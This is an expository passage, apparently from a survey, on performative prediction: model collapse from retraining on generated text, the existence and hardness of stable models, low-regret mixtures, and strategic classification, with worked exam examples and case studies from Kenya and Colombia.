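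Hardt treats human text as a stable signal. If each round's training data is a share λ of text from the latest model and 1 − λ of fresh human text, then with unlimited data, retraining reproduces this mixture exactly, so the model's distance from human text is multiplied by λ each round. Even with 90 percent generated text, an initial error halves in seven rounds. If developers keep everything in one growing pool, and 10 percent of each addition is human text, the error after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−0.1), so the number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve the error again. Keeping old data protects rare content but also preserves earlier mistakes.

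By this calculation, any fixed share of fresh human text is enough, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares are not. Sampling error can explain at least part of the difference. Suppose each round adds a new random error with a variance of 1 and carries over a fraction λ of the old error. The variance settles at 1/(1 − λ²), which is 1.3 with half human text, 5.3 with 10 percent and 50 with 1 percent. With no human text, it keeps growing. A small share of human text therefore prevents unlimited drift but can still leave a model far worse than one trained only on human text.

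The source of the generated text matters as well as its quantity. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's output. A model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on generated data, as long as the data come from a model that itself learns only from stable sources. It collapses if some chain of training data connects it to a model without a stable source.

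Tests at larger scale have also been less alarming than the 2024 experiments. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of training on generated text. Mixing natural text with text that a model had rephrased didn't harm performance at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style passages written by a model did produce some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. An earlier study had reported collapse with as little as 1 percent generated text, but its model had only 124 million parameters and was trained on children's stories. One round can't reveal errors that build up over many, so the newer result is evidence only against immediate damage. A rephrased passage retains much of the content of the human original, which may be why it does less harm than a passage written from scratch.

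Developers can try to keep generated text out of their training data by cleaning the data, marking their models' output or filtering it. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, model an adversary that feeds a generator's past output back into its training data, and prove that methods of this kind work in some cases and fail in others. Keeping generated text out of the training data may not be enough, because a model can also look up documents while answering. *RAG Collapse* finds that a model's answers become less diverse when it wrote those documents itself. Another problem is knowing how much of the training data is generated. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse gave no procedure for judging a collection of unlabeled text, so a developer who knows how much human text is enough may still be unable to tell whether a collection contains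 that much.

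## When no single stable model exists or can be found

Retraining settles on a stable model when the feedback strength ρ is below 1. When people respond more strongly or more abruptly, a stable model may not exist, or no efficient method may be able to find it. Choosing at random among several models can often avoid both problems, but it provides a weaker kind of stability.

### Decisions that turn on a cutoff

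Suppose a learner publishes a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least one half and 1 otherwise, as in the flood town, where 1 stands for a flood. Under squared loss, the best fit to an outcome of 0 is θ = 0, which makes the outcome 1, and the best fit to 1 is θ = 1, which makes the outcome 0. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use this example to show that a stable model may not exist. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and has a loss of 1 every round, while a constant forecast of one half would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same outcomes.

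No stable model exists here because of the jump at one half. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that a stable model exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the allowed models form a closed, bounded and convex region, and the sensitivity L is finite, however large. A jump makes L infinite.

Schools, hospitals and lenders often act when a score crosses a threshold, so jumps could be common. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) looked for such a jump in a system that Wisconsin launched in 2012. Each year the system estimated the probability that each student in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time, and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. It labeled students high risk if their score was below about 0.755 (a threshold of 0.785 minus an error margin of 0.03), and the state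 recommended that schools attend to these students first.

Students just above and just below the line are nearly alike except for their label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line measures the effect of the label. This design is a regression discontinuity. Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the line, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). At the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

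If the effect were 4.8 points, some students would have no correct score. For example, a group might graduate 74 percent of the time with a moderate label and 78.8 percent with a high-risk label. Any score below 0.755 would give them the high-risk label and be too low, while any higher score would give them the moderate label and be too high.

The Wisconsin study, which Farina and Perdomo cite as evidence that outcomes jump at cutoffs in practice, doesn't establish this, because both intervals include zero. The result may be weak because schools didn't know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the system, which ran until 2023, came with no rules for acting on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

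A stable model can exist even when there is a real jump for each student. If scores are well spread out, a small change to the model moves only a few students across the line, so the data for the whole state change smoothly. A model with a few weights can then be stable, even though no separate score for the group above would be stable. The jump causes the most trouble when everyone crosses the line together, as in a town with a single forecast.

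### Stable models that are hard to find

When the data change smoothly, a stable model exists at any ρ, but retraining may not reach it. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that for ρ above 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. No efficient method is known for computing such an equilibrium. They proved this by recasting a hard problem as a retraining problem.

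1. Take a continuous map T that sends every point of some region to a point of the same region. Finding a point that T leaves nearly unchanged is PPAD-hard in general.
2. Let the outcome be z = T(θ) and the loss ½‖θ − z‖². The best fit to the outcome is T(θ), so retraining applies T, and a stable model is a fixed point of T. Here ρ is the largest factor S by which T stretches distances, which may be far above 1.
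3. To bring ρ down, let the outcome be (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) for some small λ. The fixed points stay the same, but ρ is now at most 1 + λS.
4. The new map moves each point only λ times as far as T does. To find a point that T moves by less than ε′, a solver now has to find one that the new map moves by less than λε′.

In step 4, the closer ρ is to 1, the more precise the answer must be before the problem becomes hard. In the sharpest version, the outcome is an affine function of the model (a weighted sum of its parameters plus a constant). Finding a model that is stable to within ε is then PPAD-hard even if ρ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147. This limit is 1.1 for ε = 0.00147 and 1.01 for ε = 0.000147.

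Limits on the parameters make a stable model hard to find, even when the response is affine. Without limits, a stable model is a solution to a set of linear equations. If each of 40 parameters has to stay between 0 and 1, the solver must also work out which of them end up at 0, which at 1 and which in between, and there are about 10¹⁹ combinations.

All this applies even when the owner knows exactly how people will respond. Most owners have to deploy a model to find out. For them, Anagnostides and colleagues prove a lower bound that needs no unproven assumption about PPAD. Any method that learns only the best fit to each deployed model's data needs a number of fits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even when a fixed error is acceptable.

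The problem is still tractable when ρ is slightly above 1. To see why, first suppose ρ is at most 1, so retraining never increases the distance between two models. If retraining from θ produces G(θ), then any stable model is at least as close to G(θ) as to θ. A search can therefore discard everything on the side of θ facing away from G(θ).

Suppose the outcome is 0.6 − θ. Here ρ is exactly 1, and retraining from 0.5 alternates between 0.5 and 0.1 forever. A search between 0 and 1 tries 0.5, gets 0.1 and discards everything above 0.5. It tries 0.25, gets 0.35 and discards everything below 0.25. Then it tries 0.375, gets 0.225, and knows that the stable model is between 0.25 and 0.375. The answer is 0.3. (With one parameter this works for any continuous response, but with more it needs retraining not to stretch distances.)

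When ρ is slightly above 1, such cuts can be slightly wrong, and the answer becomes less accurate. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if ρ is at most 1 + ε, a related search finds a model that is stable to within about ε^(1/4), in time polynomial in the number of parameters and in log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, ρ can therefore exceed 1 by only about 0.0001 for an error of 0.1. They also cite a method by Diakonikolas that tolerates an excess proportional to the error, though its running time grows much faster as the error shrinks. The hardness result begins at an excess of the same order, so there is little room to tolerate a larger one.

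These are worst cases, with responses built to be difficult. Whether stable models are hard to find in the standard model of people gaming a classifier remains open, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding them there may be easier.

### Mixing several models

An owner who can't find a single stable model can draw a model at random from a fixed list for each case. People respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable to within ε if no single model would have beaten its average loss by more than ε on the data the mixture produced.

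In the cutoff example, suppose the learner publishes 0.5 half the time and 0.49 the other half. When it publishes 0.5, the outcome is 0 and the loss is 0.25. When it publishes 0.49, the outcome is 1 and the loss is 0.2601, so the average loss is about 0.255. Half the pooled outcomes are zeros and half are ones, so the best single forecast for them is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.005. Moving 0.49 closer to 0.5 can make this gap as small as the learner likes, but never zero, because the outcome switches to 0 at exactly 0.5.

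The learner can find such a mixture without knowing how people respond. Farina and Perdomo prove that it only has to run an algorithm with sublinear regret, keep the models θ₁, …, θ_T that it deployed, and pick one of them uniformly at random. Averaged over the random data, this mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T for any distribution map. The proof compares the deployed models with any fixed alternative θ′.

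1. On the mixture's data, the advantage of θ′ is the average, over all rounds, of the expected loss of θ_t minus the expected loss of θ′, both on the distribution D(θ_t).
2. The learner saw only a sample z_t from D(θ_t) in each round. On those samples, the average advantage of θ′ is at most Regret(T)/T, by the definition of regret.
3. The algorithm chose θ_t before z_t was drawn. Given everything that had happened so far, the sample was therefore as likely to flatter θ′ as to do it an injustice, in the sense that the error has an average of zero.
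4. The running total of these errors is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and its expected value stays at zero. The bound in step 2 therefore also holds for the expected losses in step 1.

In any one run, the total error is on the order of √T, so it becomes negligible when divided by T as T grows. The proof uses no property of D, so the data may change abruptly.

Regret is a poor measure against adversaries that react, because it evaluates an alternative on data that the alternative would never have produced. Stability is defined by the same comparison, so low regret is enough to achieve it.

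Ordinary retraining does not have low regret here. Because it fits only the latest data, it loses 1 per round, while a constant prediction would have lost 1/4. Fitting all past data gives low regret. For squared loss, the best fit is the average of the outcomes so far, and a learner that starts from 0 gets the following results.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
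| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.33 |

From round 3 onwards, the forecast is exactly one half in odd rounds, and in even rounds it rises towards one half from below. After 1,000 rounds the average loss is 0.253, while the best constant forecast would have had 0.25. The learner has found the mixture of one half and a value just below it without being told that there was a cutoff.

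For strongly convex losses, the gap shrinks as (log T)/T when the learner fits all past data. For losses that are only convex, the gap shrinks as 1/√T under gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each example. Without convexity, a stable mixture may not exist. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome equals the forecast and the loss is lower for forecasts farther from the outcome. Every mixture in this example falls short of stability by at least 1/4. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover most large models.

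The same proof works for several organizations that influence each other's data. The two lenders in the previous section, whose combined feedback of 1.1 was too strong for the contraction theorem to apply, would still have a stable mixture if both used algorithms with low regret. But that mixture consists of pairs of models that were in use at the same time, so both lenders would have to draw the same past round.

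### Counting deployments

Regret bounds are stated in terms of the number of rounds, and the method above deploys a new model each round. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of examples a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In their second paper, Farina and Perdomo therefore ask how few deployments are enough. Their algorithm repeatedly shrinks a region of candidate models.

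1. Deploy a model from the middle of the region and collect a batch of data.
2. Measure the slope of the loss at that model on those data. Keep the side of the region where the slope points to a lower loss and discard the other side.
3. Repeat until the region is tiny. What remains are the alternatives that look better than every deployed model on that model's own data. Once almost none are left, every alternative fails to beat at least one deployed model by more than a small margin.
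4. Choose weights for the deployed models so that no alternative beats their weighted average by more than that margin. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such weights exist, and the owner can compute them with no further deployments.

In the cutoff example, the algorithm repeatedly halves the search interval. It deploys 0.5, then 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, and its eighth model is about 0.496. An equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.496 is stable to within 0.002. Fitting all past data took 1,000 deployments to get within 0.003.

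With d parameters, the algorithm needs about d·log(1/ε) deployments to come within ε of stability. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, that is about 70 deployments for ten parameters and ε = 0.001, compared with about a million for gradient descent on a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when ε is below about 1/d. They recast an ordinary optimization problem as a prediction problem in which each deployment gives the value and slope of an unknown function at one point. They then apply a known limit on how fast any algorithm can minimize a function from such information.

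When ε is larger than 1/d, the older method, gradient descent, can need fewer deployments than the new algorithm because the number it needs doesn't grow directly with d. For a model with a million parameters and ε = 0.01, gradient descent needs about 10,000 deployments, while the new algorithm would need several million.

Both deployment counts can also be impractical when outcomes are slow. The Wisconsin system used more than 40 features, and an eighth-grader's graduation is four years away. For a linear model with 40 weights and ε = 0.01, the new algorithm would need about 180 consecutive deployments, which at four years each would take more than 700 years.

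When ρ is at most 1, the owner doesn't have to keep randomizing. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single model that is stable to within the same ε. The mixture has to satisfy a slightly stronger condition than stability, which the algorithm can guarantee with large enough batches. This works even at ρ = 1, where retraining can cycle, and unlike retraining, it doesn't need more deployments as ρ approaches 1. Averaging fails under strong feedback. In the cutoff example, averaging 0.5 and 0.496 gives 0.498, which always leads to an outcome of 1, so a forecast of 1 would have fitted perfectly.

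### What a stable mixture can hide

Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies only to the average over time, although they present it as an explanation of why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. Suppose a model is a point in a disc, and the data always push gradient descent at a right angle to the line from the centre. With shrinking steps, the models drift out to the edge and then circle it forever, more and more slowly. The average of the deployed models approaches the only stable model, which is at the centre, but the model in use never does. To get the guarantee, an owner has to stop learning and draw from old models, including the bad early ones. After the eight rounds in the table, a quarter of the draws would be forecasts of 0 or 1 that are completely wrong.

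A stable mixture may also be uninformative. In the cutoff example, its forecasts are no more useful than a coin toss, except to someone who notices whether each forecast is above or below one half, as the resident of the flood town does. Stability compares the mixture only with single models, which can't use that information.

A more serious drawback of the stable mixture is that the town floods every other time. Publishing a forecast of exactly one half every time gets the barriers up and prevents every flood. This constant forecast also has the lowest performative risk, 0.25, though the mixture's loss is almost the same. But it isn't stable, because an owner who retrained on years without floods would lower the forecast to 0.

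Stability also does not guarantee a low loss, and a learner with no regret can have the same problem as Vovk's decision-maker. Suppose a foundation funds a training programme only if the forecast success rate is at least one half, and funding raises the actual rate from 40 percent to 100 percent. A forecast of 40 percent is stable, with an expected squared error of 0.24, but a forecast of 100 percent is also stable and has no error.

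### Searching for the best model instead

To find the performatively optimal model, an owner has to learn how the data would change under models it isn't using. Farina and Perdomo note that all known methods make strong assumptions about how the data would change. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic assume that a new model only shifts and stretches a fixed distribution in a regular way, and Kim and Perdomo assume that predictions affect outcomes but not features.

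With this kind of assumption, a few trials can be enough. For example, the borrowers in the previous section repay more often when the bank forecasts that they will. If the bank knows that this response is linear, it can deploy θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, observe that the first group repays 70 and 80 percent of the time respectively, and calculate that the optimum is at 0.333.

The trials increase prediction error while they run, though. The stable model has an expected squared error of 0.1875, while the two trial models have errors of 0.25 and 0.2, so the trials add 0.075 in total compared with two periods of the stable model. The optimal model's error is only about 0.0042 lower per period than the stable model's, so the bank needs to use it for 18 periods of the same length to make up for the trials. Trial models that are closer together would add less error per customer, but if the difference in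 repayment is a fifth as large, the bank needs about 25 times as many customers to measure it equally well.

If the owner knows only that the performative risk changes gradually, the search takes much longer. Suppose the risk can change by no more than the largest change in any one parameter, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. To guarantee a model within 0.05 of the optimum, the owner can try a grid of models in which each parameter takes ten values. This requires 10 deployments for one parameter and ten billion for ten. A stable mixture of the same accuracy would need about 30 deployments. If the data can change abruptly, even a fine grid may miss the best model, because it could be the only good one in its neighbourhood.

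Data from one deployment can shorten the search by ruling out other models. Suppose the current model has a loss of 0.18 and an alternative has a loss of 0.30 on the same data. If deploying the alternative would change the data in a way that alters its loss by at most 0.10, its loss after deployment would be at least 0.20, so the owner can discard it without deploying it. This works best when people respond weakly, which is also when the stable model is close to the optimum.

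Even when the learner knows exactly how the target will respond, the optimum can be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best classifier when people game it is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is efficient in every case. A natural fallback is to change the decision for one type of applicant at a time until no single change helps. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even such a local optimum is hard in general. Their proof converts a network into a population of applicants so that any local optimum gives a split of the network into two groups that moving one node cannot improve. Checking whether a single move helps is easy, but no efficient method is known for finding a split that no single move improves.

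## People who adapt to a scoring rule

In *strategic classification*, a problem named by Hardt and colleagues, an institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their features. People can then change their features, with some effort or expense, but this doesn't change their *true label*, which is whether they are really qualified. The institution wants its decisions to match the true labels after everyone has responded. No efficient method is known for finding the best classifier in every case, but many scoring rules are simple enough for the institution to work out people's responses in advance.

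The problem becomes tractable if costs are *separable*, meaning that a change costs the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Every rule then has a cheapest set of features that it accepts, and people pass if they can afford to reach it. Even a complicated rule therefore sorts people by one number, the value of what they already have. The institution only needs to choose a cutoff on that number, which is easy even when the true labels follow a pattern that is hard to learn. The best cutoff may still sort people badly if the value of what they have is only weakly related to whether they are qualified.

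### An exam with a cutoff

Suppose candidates are qualified if their honest score is 70 or more. Scores are whole numbers, and each honest score belongs to one candidate. Anyone can use tricks that teach them nothing to add up to 10 points. Candidates use just enough tricks to pass, and none if they would fail anyway. The examiners later find out who was qualified and refit the cutoff to the scores they saw.

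With a cutoff of 70, the candidates with honest scores of 60 to 69 all raise their scores to exactly 70. Of the eleven candidates who show a 70, ten are unqualified, while everyone who shows 71 or more is qualified. A cutoff of 71 fits these data best. Once the examiners publish it, candidates aim for 71 instead.

| Published cutoff | Honest scores of those who show exactly the cutoff | Unqualified | Qualified |
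|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 to 70 | 10 | 1 |
| 71 | 61 to 71 | 9 | 2 |
| 74 | 64 to 74 | 6 | 5 |
| 75 | 65 to 75 | 5 | 6 |
| 80 | 70 to 80 | 0 | 11 |

The cutoff rises by a point at each refit until it reaches 75. Most of the candidates who show exactly 75 are qualified, so raising the cutoff again would add more errors on the data than it removed. Refitting stops there, with five unqualified candidates still passing. The cutoff rises to 80 only if the examiners consider a wrong pass more than ten times as bad as a wrong fail.

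Like the college that allowed for coaching, examiners who know about the tricks can commit to a higher cutoff of 80 and make no mistakes. In the terms used for retrained models, 75 is stable but not optimal. But the data alone give the examiners no reason to stay at 80. Nobody shows a score between 70 and 79 under that cutoff, so a cutoff of 70 fits equally well, and going back to it would start the chase again.

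The perfect cutoff of 80 also forces qualified candidates with honest scores of 70 to 79 to do tricks to pass. Their tricks add up to 55 points, the same total as under a cutoff of 70, where only unqualified candidates do tricks.

### Gaming and improvement

A candidate can become qualified by studying, but not by using tricks. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, distinguishes *causal* features, which alter the true label when a person changes them, from *proxies*, which don't. Paying off debt makes borrowers more creditworthy, while getting more credit cards only makes them look more creditworthy. If a rule rewards a causal feature, people respond by actually improving, and the institution has no reason to prevent that.

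Past records can't show whether a feature affects the true label or is only correlated with it. Suppose borrowers with many accounts repay more often. Managing several accounts may teach people to keep track of payments, or careful people may be offered more accounts. The records look the same either way, but if the lender starts rewarding extra accounts, repayment will rise only if the accounts themselves help. The designer therefore has to know how changing a feature would affect the true label. Podimata reports a 2020 result by Miller and colleagues that designing rules to encourage improvement and discourage gaming is equivalent to identifying these causal effects.

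If people can raise the same feature in two ways, the designer has to know how much effort each way takes, as well as the causes. If a point on the exam takes either five hours of study or one hour of tricks, candidates who care only about passing will choose the tricks.

A published rule can supply some of the missing evidence because it gives people a reason to change particular features. A lender could reward different features in different periods and see whether repayment follows. Podimata describes work by Bechavod and colleagues in which repeatedly refitting a linear model in this way recovers the true effects, even when the features are correlated. Gaming helps the lender learn, but only if the lender can observe the outcomes and tolerate rewarding some useless features along the way.

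### Goodhart's law

In its usual wording, *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Björkegren and colleagues credit the law to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work. Hardt and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it for machine learning, that a classifier open to public scrutiny loses its accuracy and becomes useless.

Taken literally, both versions are too strong. With a cutoff of 80, the exam score is a target and still sorts everyone correctly, because all candidates can add the same 10 points. The damage comes from differences in how easily people can game the measure. Suppose there are two candidates at each honest score, one who can add 10 points with coaching and one who can't afford coaching and can add only 4. A cutoff of 80 now fails the six qualified candidates without coaching whose honest scores are 70 to 75. A cutoff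 of 74 sorts the candidates without coaching correctly but passes six unqualified candidates with coaching. Every cutoff in between also produces six mistakes, so the examiners can only choose how to divide them between the two groups.

Gaming can even make a measure more accurate. If qualified people find it easier to game, then gaming is a sign of being qualified. Björkegren and colleagues found in a simulation that gaming improved the predictions of an ordinary rule in this case. Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency. How much accuracy a measure loses depends on how hard different people find it to game, and the institution has to measure that difficulty.

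### The Kenyan smartphone experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a *strategy-robust* rule that takes such costs into account and minimizes the error that remains after people respond to it.

A case with one behaviour shows how this works. Let x be the behaviour without any incentive, and suppose it equals the correct payment exactly, with a standard deviation of 1. If the rule pays β per unit, person i fakes an extra βg_i units, where g_i measures how easily they can do so. The rule can subtract the average amount of faking from everyone's payment, so only the differences between people matter. If g also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to x, the mean squared error is

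(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The term (1 − β)² is the loss from giving too little weight to a useful behaviour, and β⁴ is the loss from differences in how much people fake.

| Rule | β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to behaviour without incentives | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refitted until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The rule that ignores faking does no better than paying everyone the average. When the rules use several behaviours, the strategy-robust rule also moves weight from those that are easy to fake to those that are hard to fake. A common alternative is to use only features that seem hard to fake. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats every feature as either impossible or effortless to fake, when most are in between.

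*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) estimates the costs of changing behaviour from weekly challenges on participants' phones in Kenya. In some weeks the app offered nothing for changing behaviour, and in others it offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. The estimates in the online appendix imply that a reward of one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call would produce about two extra calls. The 2020 version of the paper also estimates that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

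In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard or a strategy-robust rule, and randomized whether participants saw the formula, along with sliders for calculating what they would earn. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23 percent and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3 percent. The loss was thus 59 percent smaller under the robust rules. The standard error of that estimate is almost 19 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 22 to 96 percent.

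The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about the value of such scores. In the 2020 analysis, a dozen phone habits explained only about 2 percent of the differences between people in income or intelligence, so gaming could not reduce accuracy much. Each challenge also lasted only a week, and people might find easier tricks over several years. The researchers tried to allow for this by holding focus groups to find the best tricks and by discussing with participants, at the start, ways to change their phone habits.

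The method depends on good cost estimates, and experiments are an expensive way to get them. Björkegren and colleagues therefore also asked people what they would do for a hypothetical reward. Their model predicts that for income, a robust rule based on these answers would have an error of $3.64 once people knew the rule, compared with $3.59 for one based on the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, it predicts that the survey-based rule would do no better than the standard one. When gaming is severe, even poor estimates can be better than none. In an extreme simulation in the 2020 version, the standard rule had a squared error of 3,961 and the robust rule 1.9. The robust rule's error was 10.8 when it used costs twice their true value and ignored the links between behaviours.

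### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, officials apparently did much of the gaming, not the people being scored. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied about 18 million urban records from interviews that municipalities conducted between 1994 and 2003. Each family received a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance.

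Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula for the score. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and this gap grew in later years. Household surveys in which nobody had a reason to cheat showed no such gap. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores, so most of the cheating must have involved the answers rather than the final score. In one municipality, interviewers recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

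Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent fell below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in a national survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. The gap at the cutoff was larger where mayoral races were tighter, which suggests that politicians were trading low scores for votes. Camacho and Conover (2011) also describe an earlier tactic, in which some local politicians timed the interviews around elections.

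The evidence that releasing the formula caused the cheating is strong but not conclusive, because there was no comparison group of municipalities without the formula. The public was also learning during those years that an interview alone didn't qualify a family, which gave politicians another reason to lower scores. A strategy-robust rule based on how hard it is for households to change their scores would not have helped much, because an official who can alter a file can easily produce any score. Closer monitoring might have helped more, since Camacho and Conover found suggestive evidence that the gap was smaller where more people read newspapers and there were more community organizations.

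### Hiding the rule

The Colombian case seems to favour secrecy, and fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping credit scores secret. But Hardt and colleagues point out that rules can leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) model an institution that keeps its rule secret, while people estimate the rule from the data available to them and respond to their estimate.

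Secrecy can also hurt the institution. Suppose the examiners keep the cutoff of 80 secret and candidates believe it is 75. Candidates with honest scores of 75 to 79 think they have already passed and don't raise their scores, while those with 70 to 74 raise theirs only to 75. All ten of these qualified candidates fail, though they would have passed if the examiners had published the cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues call the difference in error between a hidden and a published rule the *price of opacity*, and Podimata reports that it can be positive or negative.

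An institution can also reveal part of the rule. In a 2024 model by Cohen and colleagues, which Podimata describes, people start with the same beliefs about what the rule might be. The institution releases enough information for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to game the rule. This works only if the institution knows what people believe and people can't learn more from each other.

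### Choosing between rules at random

An institution can publish two rules and toss a coin to choose between them after each applicant has prepared, instead of hiding a single rule. Suppose an employer can use either a written test or an interview, and unqualified applicants fail both unless they pay for coaching, which costs 1.5 for each. As in Hardt and colleagues' model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1. If the employer announces the written test, coaching for it gains an unqualified applicant 2 and costs 1.5, so they all pay. If a coin decides, coaching for only one of the two gains 1 on average and still costs 1.5, while coaching for both gains 2 and costs 3. No one pays for coaching, and the employer rejects all the unqualified applicants.

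The coin works only when coaching for each test costs between 1 and 2. At a cost of 0.8, applicants would pay for both, since the total of 1.6 is less than 2. Above 2, nobody would pay even for a test that the employer had announced. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) found the same pattern in simulations with three datasets. A random choice between two decision trees was more accurate than the best single tree only at intermediate costs of gaming. At the most favourable cost for each dataset, the gain was 8 points on loan data, 13 on card fraud and 15 on house prices. The simulated applicants responded perfectly. Using more than two trees added little.

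In theory, the best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best single rule, because a mixture can put all its weight on one rule. The main advantage of a mixture over a secret rule is that people can't learn to evade it. Geary and Gouk let simulated applicants share reports of past decisions, with 5 percent of the reports wrong. On the fraud data, a hidden decision tree was at first at least as accurate as the published mixture, but within 100 reports the applicants had learned enough about the tree to make it less accurate. More reports didn't help them against the mixture, because they couldn't use past random draws to predict the next one.

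Randomized rules can give two applicants with the same record different results, and some qualified applicants may fail only because they drew the rule that suits them less well. Podimata notes that such rules can be legally problematic, and Björkegren and colleagues object that randomization undermines a major goal of transparency, which is to let people know how the institution will judge them. Geary and Gouk reply that an institution using a single robust rule also knowingly rejects some qualified people. They accept that an institution that randomizes may need audits to show that it draws the rules as announced.

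### Ordinary regret and Stackelberg regret

An institution that doesn't know how people will respond has to learn a good rule while using it. Dong, Roth and colleagues measure its progress by *Stackelberg regret* in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017). This is policy regret when people react only to the current rule, so the comparison with the best fixed rule accounts for how people would have responded to that rule. If the people come from a fixed distribution and Stackelberg regret per round goes to zero, the institution approaches a Stackelberg equilibrium.

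Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that a learner cannot always keep both this and ordinary regret low. Their example has four types of people and two possible rules, here called A and B. The table gives each rule's error rate on the features that people show in response to each rule.

| | People respond to A | People respond to B |
|---|---|---|
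| Error rate of A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Error rate of B | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A is the better rule to publish, because its error rate is 0.20 once people respond to it, compared with 0.25 for B. But B makes fewer errors on any data the learner could collect, much as defection beat cooperation in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the learner uses B in a share p of the rounds, its ordinary regret per round is 0.15(1 − p) and its Stackelberg regret per round is 0.05p. Ordinary regret goes to zero only if the learner nearly always uses B, and Stackelberg regret only if it nearly always uses A. A standard algorithm such as Hedge will therefore settle on B, the worse rule, if it is given how each rule would have scored the features people showed.

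Chen and colleagues' algorithm aims for low Stackelberg regret. It requires a known limit on how much people can change their features, which is 10 points in the exam. A candidate who shows a 60 therefore has an honest score between 50 and 60, and would pass under any cutoff up to 60 and fail under any cutoff above 70. The examiners are unsure only about the cutoffs from 61 to 70, so one observation reveals the result of most rules that the learner didn't use.

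### The burden on honest people

Low Stackelberg regret means only that the institution makes few mistakes. It does not include the costs people bear to get the right result. Milli and colleagues, whose 2019 work Podimata summarizes, define the *social burden* of a rule as the minimum cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. In the exam with equal access to tricks, the social burden is zero for a cutoff of 70 and 55 points for a cutoff of 80. They prove a general trade-off between the institution's accuracy and the welfare of the people it judges, and also prove that the costs of a robust rule can fall mostly on disadvantaged groups.

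Podimata also reports a 2019 result by Hu and colleagues about the mistakes that remain. When one group can game the scoring more easily than another, the equilibrium rule wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged group and wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged one. The same is true of the exam in which half the candidates have no coaching, for any cutoff between 74 and 80.

Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's coaching can leave everyone worse off, including the institution. The exam example shows part of the reason. Suppose the examiners use a cutoff of 74, and a grant then lets the group without coaching add 10 points, as the other group can. The examiners can now raise the cutoff to 80 and make no mistakes. The same candidates from the subsidized group pass as before, but some of them now need 10 points of tricks instead of four. Qualified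 candidates in the other group also have to use more tricks.

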